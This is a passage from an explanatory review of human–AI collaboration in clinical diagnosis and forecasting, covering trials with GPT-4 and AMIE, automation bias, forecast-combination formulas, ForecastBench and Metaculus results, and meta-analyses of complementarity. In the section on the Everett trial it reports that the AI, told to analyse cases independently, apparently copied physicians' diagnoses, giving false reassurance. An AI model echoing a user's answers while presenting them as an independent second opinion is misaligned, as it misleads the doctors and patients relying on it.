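AMIE raised coverage more than searching did, but clinicians who used it put the correct diagnosis first hardly more often than those who searched. In the coverage formula, AMIE mainly increased c, the chance that the right answer was available, while searching may have increased s, the chance of picking it out, more than AMIE did. Doctors who look up a disease read about its typical features, which could help them rank possible diagnoses as well as find them.

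However, the AMIE group started with lower coverage than the search group, about 31% against about 36%, judging by how many lists changed. With AMIE, 73 lists gained the correct diagnosis and 11 lost it. With searching, 37 gained it and 12 lost it. AMIE therefore raised coverage by about 20 points, against 8 for searching, and its contribution to first-place diagnoses may also be larger than it appears from the final figures.

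AMIE's longer lists explain little of its advantage over the clinicians. AMIE always gave ten diagnoses, while unaided clinicians averaged about six. But when McDuff and colleagues cut AMIE's list in each case to the length of the clinician's, its coverage was still 59.4%.

Clinicians with AMIE did not match its coverage, which is more surprising. A clinician gives up much less by adding a diagnosis to a list than by replacing a treatment, and could have reached AMIE's coverage of about 59% by copying its ten diagnoses. Clinicians asked AMIE about three questions per case and listed an average of 7.6 diagnoses, so they must have left out some correct suggestions or never asked the question that would have produced them. A shorter list is still useful in practice because each additional diagnosis can lead to more tests.

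### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

An early trial found almost no benefit from giving doctors a chatbot. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which in late 2023 randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on up to six written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers wrote the prompt.

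*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, because the confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. The trial also did not test why physicians failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

The scores measure diagnostic reasoning, not the share of correct diagnoses. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Of the 19 points available, 12 were for the findings and only four for the final diagnosis and next steps. A language model can list findings thoroughly without tiring, so its 92% may overstate its advantage in identifying the disease.

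A later trial with the same cases and scoring system produced a clear gain. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to offer five diagnoses, compare them with the physician's own and criticise both. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then revised their answers.

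Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first and 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Physicians did 8.9% better on the four points for final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first (p = 0.026).

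This favours letting the AI go first, whereas the research on overreliance supports having people form their own judgement first. The conflict may come from a flaw in the arrangement where the physician went first. The AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it seems to have copied from them. In a sample of 29 cases from this arrangement, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen any answers, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time.

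An AI that repeats the doctor's three diagnoses has room for only two new ones among its five. Its agreement also gives false reassurance, because it looks like an independent second opinion. Having the doctor answer first can therefore protect the doctor's independence but make the AI's answers depend on the doctor's. In a better test, both would analyse the case separately before either was shown the other's answers.

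The gain for physicians who went first may not be entirely due to the AI either. According to the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the 75% figure for unaided physicians comes from this group's initial answers. These physicians then saw the AI's analysis and looked at the case again, but the trial had no group that revised its answers without AI. After revision, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

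Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the earlier trial to the collaborative design, since physicians without AI scored about the same in both trials, as did the AI alone. However, the comparison between trials was not randomized. Participants in the second trial were more familiar with AI, and a facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case. Giving the AI the whole case may account for much of the improvement.

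### Flawed advice to doctors trained in AI

If doctors misuse AI because they do not understand it, training should help. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial of *automation bias*, which is overreliance on an automated system. *NEJM AI* published the results in April 2026. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked on six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted serious errors into the other group's suggestions.

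About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, and those exposed to flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the average score was 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 14 points lower with flawed ones, while the accuracy of the top diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. If the AI had no effect on the 30% who did not consult it, the average gap in reasoning scores among those who did would be about 20 points.

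The trial shows that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the AI are not enough to protect doctors from bad advice. It cannot show whether access to AI helps overall, because both groups had access and differed only in whether the advice was good or bad. AI-Rx nevertheless presents the gap between them as harm from using AI. The trial also does not show that the training was useless, because there was no untrained group, and physicians without the course might have followed even more of the errors.

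In the sepsis experiment, physicians received a suboptimal recommendation in about four cases out of six and still did at least as well as unaided physicians. Part of the contrast with the NEJM AI trial arises because that trial compared flawed advice with perfect advice rather than with no advice. The sepsis AI's recommendations were also often one step from a good plan, while Qazi and colleagues inserted errors meant to be clinically significant. Most of the sepsis physicians considered themselves experts in the decision they were making, and the AI gave them a brief recommendation rather than a fluent argument.

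### Coverage, accuracy and order compared

The next table compares the experiments that measured physicians alone, the AI alone and the two together. The scores mean different things in each experiment, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Experiment | Physicians alone | AI alone | Physicians with AI | Order of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, reasoning score | 74% | 92% | 76% | Physicians consulted the AI as they liked |
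| Everett and colleagues, reasoning score | 75% | 87% | 85% | AI first |
| Everett and colleagues, reasoning score | 75% | 87% | 82% | Physician first |
| McDuff and colleagues, correct diagnosis on the list | about 31% | 59.1% | 51.7% | Physician first |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, optimal treatment with one recommendation | 47.1% | 31.8% | 56.3% | AI's plan shown with the case |

In the diagnostic experiments, the AI alone scored higher than physicians alone, and physicians with AI scored in between. Using AI closed about a tenth of the gap between physicians and the AI in the trial by Goh and colleagues, three-quarters in the study by McDuff and colleagues, and more than four-fifths in the trial by Everett and colleagues when the AI went first. Results varied less with who went first in the Everett trial than they did between that trial and the Goh trial, which suggests that how physicians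 put a case to the AI can matter more than who goes first.

Sepsis treatment is the only decision here in which the AI alone did worse than the physicians, and the only one in which physicians using AI scored higher than either did alone. How well the AI did alone was therefore a poor guide to its value as an adviser. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a review that pooled results from several trials, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform the AI alone, and described the evidence as highly uncertain.

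Only McDuff and colleagues measured coverage directly. The trials by Goh and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues used a scoring system that gives points for plausible diagnoses, so a list can earn all of those points without including the correct diagnosis. The sepsis list always included the single recommended treatment, so it contained an optimal plan in at least about a third of the cases. Better coverage did not improve decisions in the sepsis experiment, because physicians had trouble telling good options from bad ones.

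### What written cases leave out

All these experiments used written cases, or vignettes, instead of patients in a doctor's care. Someone had already examined the patient, ordered tests and decided which findings to include. In a clinic, the doctor has to do this, and if the doctor misses an important question, the right diagnosis can be missing from both the doctor's list and the AI's. An AI that does well on a finished summary may do much worse with incomplete notes.

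A summary also leaves out things that only the doctor would know. In comments on the sepsis experiment, 22 physicians said that more details, such as findings from a bedside examination, would help them decide. That information could make them better at correcting the AI. Others pointed out that doctors continuously reassess real patients. A doctor who gives half a litre of fluid can watch how the patient responds and adjust the treatment, so a poor first choice may do less harm than it appears to in the experiment. But a busy doctor with many patients may check an AI's advice less carefully than a volunteer in a study.

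The cases also differ from those in ordinary practice. McDuff and colleagues used published diagnostic puzzles, and Sivaraman and colleagues chose complex cases. Most patients have more common problems, for which doctors already follow established guidelines and an AI may have little to add. The vignettes therefore cannot show how much AI advice would change the average decision in a hospital.

The main limitation is that none of the choices in these experiments affected a patient's health. The sepsis panel rated which treatments were likely to help, and specialists disagreed about 28 of the 88 treatments enough to need a discussion. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment and the treatment works.

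According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a generative AI tool tested in primary care clinics was safe and improved the quality of clinicians' decisions, but it did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. Many primary care patients recover whatever the doctor decides, so a real benefit would be hard to detect, and some benefits may take years to appear.

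## Making decisions with AI forecasts

A doctor who chooses a sepsis treatment is also making a forecast, because the best plan is the one most likely to help the patient. An AI can supply this forecast and leave the choice to the doctor. In expected-utility terms, the AI assigns probabilities to the outcomes of options already in the option set. Errors in those probabilities do harm when they change the ranking of the options.

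Suppose a concert organiser can use a park or a hall. The park is worth 100 if the day stays dry and 20 if it rains, while the hall is worth 60 either way. If the chance of rain is p, the park's expected value is 100 − 80p, so the park is better when p is below 50%. If the true chance is 40%, the park's expected value is 68. A forecast of 10% would still lead the organiser to pick the park, whereas a forecast of 55%, though much closer to the truth, would lead them to pick the hall and lose 8 on average.

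### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually score probability forecasts with the *Brier score*. They count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and average the squared differences between the forecasts and these outcomes. A lower score is better. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores

- (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains
- (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry

Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. In the concert example, the 10% forecast has an expected score of 0.33 and the 55% forecast has 0.26, so the forecast that leads to the worse choice gets the better score. The Brier score is a better guide when many people use the same forecasts for decisions with different thresholds, because any error misleads some of them and larger errors mislead more.

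### Combining two forecasts

If a person and an AI forecast the same quantity, a weighted average of the two can be more accurate than either. Bates and Granger published the classic method for finding the weights in 1969. Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, with errors that have standard deviations σ_a for the AI and σ_h for the person, and a correlation of ρ. If the person's forecast gets weight w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the mean squared error is

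(1 − w)²σ_a² + w²σ_h² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_aσ_h

and the weight that makes it smallest is

w = (σ_a² − ρσ_aσ_h) / (σ_a² + σ_h² − 2ρσ_aσ_h)

When the person is the less accurate of the two, this weight is positive only if ρ is below σ_a/σ_h. A weaker forecaster can therefore improve a stronger one, provided their errors differ enough. With σ_a = 1 and σ_h = 1.5, the AI alone has a mean squared error of 1 and the person alone 2.25, and the correlation must be below 0.67:

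| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Error with the best weight | Error with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.34 |

Splitting the difference is a natural way to settle a disagreement, but here it beats the AI alone only if the correlation is below 0.25. At 0.4, the person has something to contribute and a plain average still wastes it. (At 0.7, the formula gives a slightly negative weight, which would move the forecast away from the person's. The gain would be about 0.2%, too little to be worth the trouble.)

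*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested the same idea on 4,974 yes-or-no questions. Most already had a forecast from a crowd or a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. Statistical models supplied the forecasts for the rest. Four language models then answered the questions without seeing those forecasts or searching for information. The researchers combined each model's answer with the existing forecast by giving the model a weight. For example, if a market puts the chance of an interest-rate cut at 70% and a model puts it at 55%, a 20% weight on the model gives 67%. They estimated the weights from questions whose outcomes were already known when each forecast was made.

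The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but adding the models' forecasts to the existing ones improved them by 3.35% (confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The models helped more where few people had traded or made a forecast. The value they added fell by about half when the models were given the existing forecast before answering. Similarly, the diagnostic AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues tended to repeat the diagnoses that physicians had already given it.

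The models answered after the events had happened. All had training cutoffs at least 31 days before the forecast date, but Tiwari and colleagues cannot rule out that some information about outcomes leaked into the training data. The gain also came from weights that a computer estimated from thousands of past questions, and a person who blends two forecasts by feel may choose much worse weights.

### Managers who adjust a computer's forecast

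Companies have long combined computer forecasts with human judgment. In many supply chains, a computer forecasts demand for each product and planners then adjust the figure, as Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) describe in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. The planners are supposed to account for exceptional circumstances that the statistical model does not include.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and found that planners had adjusted 75% of them. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy. Small ones made no material difference and sometimes reduced it, though the planners usually felt they had good reasons for them. A plausible explanation is that planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and small ones when they merely want to improve on the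 forecast they were given.

Fildes and colleagues also found that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it, and that upward adjustments were more often in the wrong direction. This suggests a general bias towards optimism, whereas the formula for w assumes unbiased errors. A company could correct for such a bias by shrinking its planners' upward adjustments before using them.

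Later data support most of this. *Forecast value added in demand planning* pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, typically improved them.

### Forecasting with a language model to consult

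A planner usually receives one number from the computer, but someone using a language model can ask for its reasons and argue with them. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people an AI assistant and asked them to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of commercial flights in operation on 31 December 2023. Two groups used GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers instructed one group's assistant to follow the habits of *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and the other's to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before). A control group used a much weaker model that did not make forecasts.

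The deliberately poor assistant was as bad as the researchers intended. When they asked it for direct forecasts of the six quantities, its answers were too high by between 13% and 471%. The good assistant was closer on every question, and its worst answer was 55% too low. The table shows the errors of the people who used them, on a scale that makes the questions comparable:

| Assistant | Average error, six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question | Error of the group's median forecast without the Bitcoin question |
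|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Poor assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's errors, by 24% and 28%, and the difference between the two was not significant. One question strongly influenced this result. It asked for the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which many participants may have confused with the price of a bitcoin. People with the poor assistant answered it on a more realistic scale. Without this question, the good assistant was significantly better than the poor one, but the researchers had not planned to exclude any questions.

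Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may help people even if its forecasts are poor. A bad number may also be better than none. Someone with no idea how many commercial flights operate worldwide will do better with the poor assistant's figure, which was 46% too high, than with a wild guess.

The last column is a reason for caution, because without the Bitcoin question, the poor assistant improved the average individual's forecast but made the group's median forecast much worse than the control group's. When people forecast unaided, guesses that are too high and too low partly cancel out in the median, but an assistant that always errs upwards can push everyone's forecasts up. With all six questions included, the group with the poor assistant had the most accurate median, so Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about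 groups.

The experiment also does not show whether there was augmentation or complementarity. The control group had an AI too, so nobody forecast alone, and the researchers did not score the assistants' own forecasts on the same scale as people's.

### How people use the assistant

A small pilot study did include people alone and AI alone. For Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, 77 students and other adults from the Berkeley area forecast events that people were betting on at Polymarket, a prediction market. They worked in teams of three, with or without a language model, but each entered their own forecasts. Ming then sorted the people with AI into three groups according to how they had worked:

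| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged a score of about 0.136 (lower is better), barely better than people without it and much worse than the AI alone. Nine of them beat all four models, the best of which scored 0.046, and came close to the market's score. Another nine did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. These nine had formed a guess before using the AI, as research on overreliance often recommends, but they seem to have used the AI to confirm their guess rather than test it.

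Ming found that the nine successful people scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to take another person's perspective. General cognitive ability predicted accuracy among people without AI but not among people with it. These findings need replication, because the groups are tiny and Ming assigned people to them afterwards. People also chose their own way of working, so the study cannot show that others would improve by copying the successful nine. The figure of 0.104 is also puzzling, because people who had simply copied the AI should have scored about 0.055.

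The formula for combining forecasts suggests that an average participant had little to add. With scores of 0.147 and 0.055, the participant's forecast should get positive weight only if the correlation between the errors is below √(0.055/0.147), or about 0.61. Errors in forecasting events are often highly correlated, because almost everyone is wrong when something unlikely happens.

### Superforecasters and AI in 2026

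AI systems have only recently caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes an earlier round, in which superforecasters scored better than the best language model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. At the time, the institute expected language models to match superforecasters in late 2026.

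In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and has several models make forecasts that another model then reconciles. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often need judgement about one-off events. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had still put the best AI behind superforecasters on those questions, with a Brier score of about 0.059 against 0.039 (lower is better).

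Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and have not competed since. Because the AI systems answer newer questions, ForecastBench has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The institute says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with so many AI systems entering, one may eventually match the human score by luck. Both objections are sound, though the company has a commercial interest in disputing parity.

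Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old predictions by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same months. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

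| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Combining the bots' forecasts helped only when there was some selection of which bots to include. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

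On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth. A developer in Texas built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The questions covered only about four months, so the result does not extend to forecasts several years ahead.

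These contests compare people with AI, but don't test whether superforecasters working with AI do better than either alone. Top forecasters also already use AI for research, so the human scores don't show how well people forecast without it. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic told Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI like another professional whose predictions help him improve his own.

When a person and an AI are equally accurate, there is good reason to combine their forecasts. The best weights are one half each, and the mean squared error falls to (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either forecast alone, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Even with a correlation of 0.8, that is a reduction of 10%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that is about as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench. It is less accurate than busy prediction markets, but its forecasts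 still add information to the market's.

But few people facing a decision can call on a superforecaster. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from a team of them costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while an AI forecast from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Most users can realistically choose only between the AI's forecast, their own, and some mixture of the two.

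### Forecasts that depend on the choice

Most questions in forecasting contests are about what will happen, but someone choosing among options needs *conditional* forecasts, which predict what would happen under each option. For example, a city council deciding whether to cut the police budget wants to know how many crimes to expect if it makes the cut and how many if it doesn't.

AI systems seem to be weaker at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the post. The institute was preparing a better test. Experts interviewed for the post expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

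Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, because the condition may be correlated with an outcome without causing it. If a city tends to cut its police budget when crime is already falling, a forecaster would rightly predict less crime in years with a cut, even though the cut itself might increase crime. The sepsis AI had the same problem with vasopressors, because doctors withdraw them from patients who are already recovering. Decision-makers need a *causal* forecast of the difference the choice itself would make. These forecasts are also harder to score, since only one of the options happens.

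### Did better forecasts lead to better decisions?

The studies by Schoenegger and colleagues, Ming, and Tiwari and colleagues measured forecast accuracy, as do ForecastBench and Metaculus. None of them measured the outcomes of decisions that people made using a forecast.

Betting provides the closest evidence on decisions made with AI forecasts, because a bet is a decision with a measurable result. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi, a prediction market, had gained 6% since June, and that a developer at the start-up Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. People who lost money with AI forecasts are less likely to make the news. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of Mantic says customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions, but the article doesn't report the results of those decisions.

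*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarises a study of retailers where people worked with an AI's demand forecasts. Accuracy rose and the companies wasted fewer products, but overall sales fell.

A hypothetical bakery shows how this can happen. It earns 5 on every cake it sells and loses 1 on every cake it throws away, and daily demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. If it bakes the 100 cakes that an accurate forecast predicts, it throws away 8 a day on average, misses 8 sales and earns 452. If it bakes 119, it throws away 21 but misses only 2 sales, and earns 470. A baker who used to bake extra cakes out of caution might therefore earn less after switching to the number an accurate forecast predicts. The forecast would be more useful if it included the spread of demand as well as the average.

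The clearest evidence on decisions comes from a field experiment at a spare-parts chain. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) tested whether merchants should be able to override the forecasts that an algorithm used to manage stock. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to the paper's web appendix. Letting merchants override the forecasts raised profits by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving everything to the algorithm.

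This result concerns the value of human intervention in an automated system, not the value of giving people an AI's forecast, and the forecasts did not come from a language model. But it shows why accuracy is an incomplete test of whether intervention is worthwhile. Planners' adjustments improve accuracy for little more than half of products, but they can still be worth their cost if they correct the most expensive errors.

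## When the hybrid beats both the person and the AI

The merchants at the spare-parts chain earned more by overriding an algorithm than the algorithm would have earned alone. The average hybrid does not outperform the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The search found 5,126 papers, and the 74 that qualified reported 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes.

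Each effect size is a Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Hybrid compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
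| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

The hybrid can do better on average than both the person and the AI and still do worse in each case than the better of the two, because the person is better in some cases and the AI in others. This happens when the hybrid's performance always falls between theirs.

The results also vary widely around the average. The hybrid was more accurate than both the person and the AI in 140 (44%) of the 315 effect sizes for decision accuracy, so complementarity is fairly common.

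### Which partner is better, and at what

Vaccaro and colleagues compared the results for different kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Effect sizes | g against the better partner |
|---|---|---|
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| Creating content | 34 | +0.19, not significant |
| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 |
| Deciding: yes or no | 132 | −0.53 |
| Deciding: several categories | 180 | +0.11, not significant |
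| Deciding: a number | 24 | −0.81 |

The largest difference in results was between cases where the person was better alone and cases where the AI was. When the AI was better, the hybrid beat the person by 0.74 but did worse than the AI alone.

The same contrast appears between two tasks from Cabrera and colleagues, which had the same AI accuracy, interface and pool of participants. The hybrid beat both the person and the AI on bird images, where people were better than the AI, but not on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

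A rough calculation supports this, assuming that people's and the AI's errors were independent and that the hybrid kept every answer on which both were right. To reach 90% accuracy on birds, the hybrid must have chosen the right answer in about 86% of the cases where only the person or only the AI was right. On reviews, the figure is about 60%, lower than the 69% it would have reached by always following the AI.

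The difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant, although the gain for creation tasks was not. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks offer more opportunities to divide the work, because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

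The difference between types of decision is more relevant to option sets. Hybrids did much better when choosing among several categories than when answering yes-or-no questions. Having more categories lets a hybrid reach an answer that neither partner proposed first, but these tasks also seem to have been harder for the AIs studied. On such tasks the hybrid beat the AI alone by 0.87, which suggests that the AI was often the weaker partner. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each factor separately, so their figures can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

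### Old systems and a hard benchmark

Only 9% of the effect sizes come from creation tasks, too few for a firm conclusion. Most of the AI systems were also classifiers from before language models became widespread. The losses were concentrated in experiments with simpler models, which averaged −0.59, while those with deep learning averaged −0.02. The effect rose by year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues see possible signs of progress, though it is slow compared with that of AI itself.

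The benchmark is hard to beat, partly because it is the higher of the person's and the AI's scores, chosen after both are measured. If the two are equally good and an experiment measures each with a standard error of 0.1, the higher score is on average about 0.06 too high. This version of the optimizer's curse makes it slightly harder for the hybrid to come out ahead when scores are close, but it is much too small to explain a loss of 0.54.

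Comparing the hybrid only with the person alone would be an easier benchmark, but *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can beat their unaided performance just by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are. The gain of 0.64 over people alone may also be an overestimate, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies with large gains of this kind. They found no such signs for comparisons with whichever of the person or the AI does better alone.

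According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the first draft covered only 25 papers and included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3. One referee recommended dropping the main GPT-3 study and expanding the review, and the researchers did both.

Another referee objected to the focus on average performance. Hospitals and courts keep people involved mainly to catch rare, serious errors, and in software an error rate of even 0.1% can be crippling. Suppose an AI errs in 2% of cases and each error does 50 units of harm, while a supervised AI errs in 4% of cases and each error does 10. The AI alone is more accurate, but its errors do 1.0 units of harm per case on average, compared with 0.4 under supervision. The researchers agreed that such settings need measures that include the harm errors do. They could not calculate such a measure from their data, so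 little can be inferred from the average of −0.23 about whether supervision prevents disasters.

In a third exchange, a referee objected to the researchers' use of "weak synergy" for an improvement over the person alone. The referee argued that Google, Word and Photoshop also improve people's work, and that synergy should mean a benefit to both sides. The published version uses the term "augmentation" instead.

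### Experiments with generative AI

Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, the hybrid outperformed the person alone by 0.53. It did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced that gap to 0.20.

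These intervals overlap with the earlier ones, so the figures don't show that hybrids have become worse, only that replacing classifiers with language models has not produced complementarity on average. The second comparison uses only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments because most researchers still do not measure how the AI performs alone.

Hybrids did better against both benchmarks when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. Gains over the person alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, although explanations had made no difference in the 2024 analysis. The larger gains fit the finding by Bansal and colleagues that explanations lead people to accept more of an AI's recommendations. All these comparisons are exploratory, and studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

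AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from another company checked separate samples. The second AI agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full papers, and found no wrong statistics in 30 papers. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind current models.

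### Similar accuracy

In the model of shortlists, complementarity requires partners of similar accuracy, and the gap must be smaller if the AI is ahead. Campagner and colleagues offer a test in seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then decided. The first three columns of figures show accuracy. The last two, calculated from the published counts, show how often clinicians kept a right answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they ended up right when only the AI had been right:

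| Study | Clinician | AI | Together | Right answers kept | Corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Bowel lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
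| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

The hybrid beat both the clinicians and the AI in the three studies where the clinicians were slightly better than the AI, and in none of the four where the AI was better. In those four, clinicians kept at least 85% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but they did worse than the AI because they rejected most of its corrections. This suggests a different problem from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues see in these results, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

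In two of the endoscopy studies, clinicians handled the AI's advice slightly better when judging bleeding risk than when assessing colitis, by both measures. Yet complementarity occurred only in the colitis study. There, clinicians started ahead of the AI, so accepting a few of its corrections was enough. On bleeding risk they started ten points behind, and using the advice in much the same way closed only half the gap. The result in the meta-analysis may have the same explanation. People who make the final decision tend to stay close to their own judgement, which puts complementarity within reach only if that judgement was better than the AI's.

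None of these studies compared the hybrid with clinicians who took a second look without AI, so reconsideration may explain some of the gains. This matters most for the X-rays, where only seven orthopaedists took part and 10 of the 14 decisions on which both partners were initially wrong ended up right. Five of the studies used a simulated AI. Clinicians accepted about four-fifths of the corrections in the two studies with a real AI tool and at most 41% in the others.

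### Errors that differ

Two partners who make the same mistakes cannot correct each other, even if they are similarly accurate. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how much the mistakes of people and image classifiers overlap. Both assigned each of 4,800 distorted photos to one of 16 categories, and people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two classifiers, or one of each.

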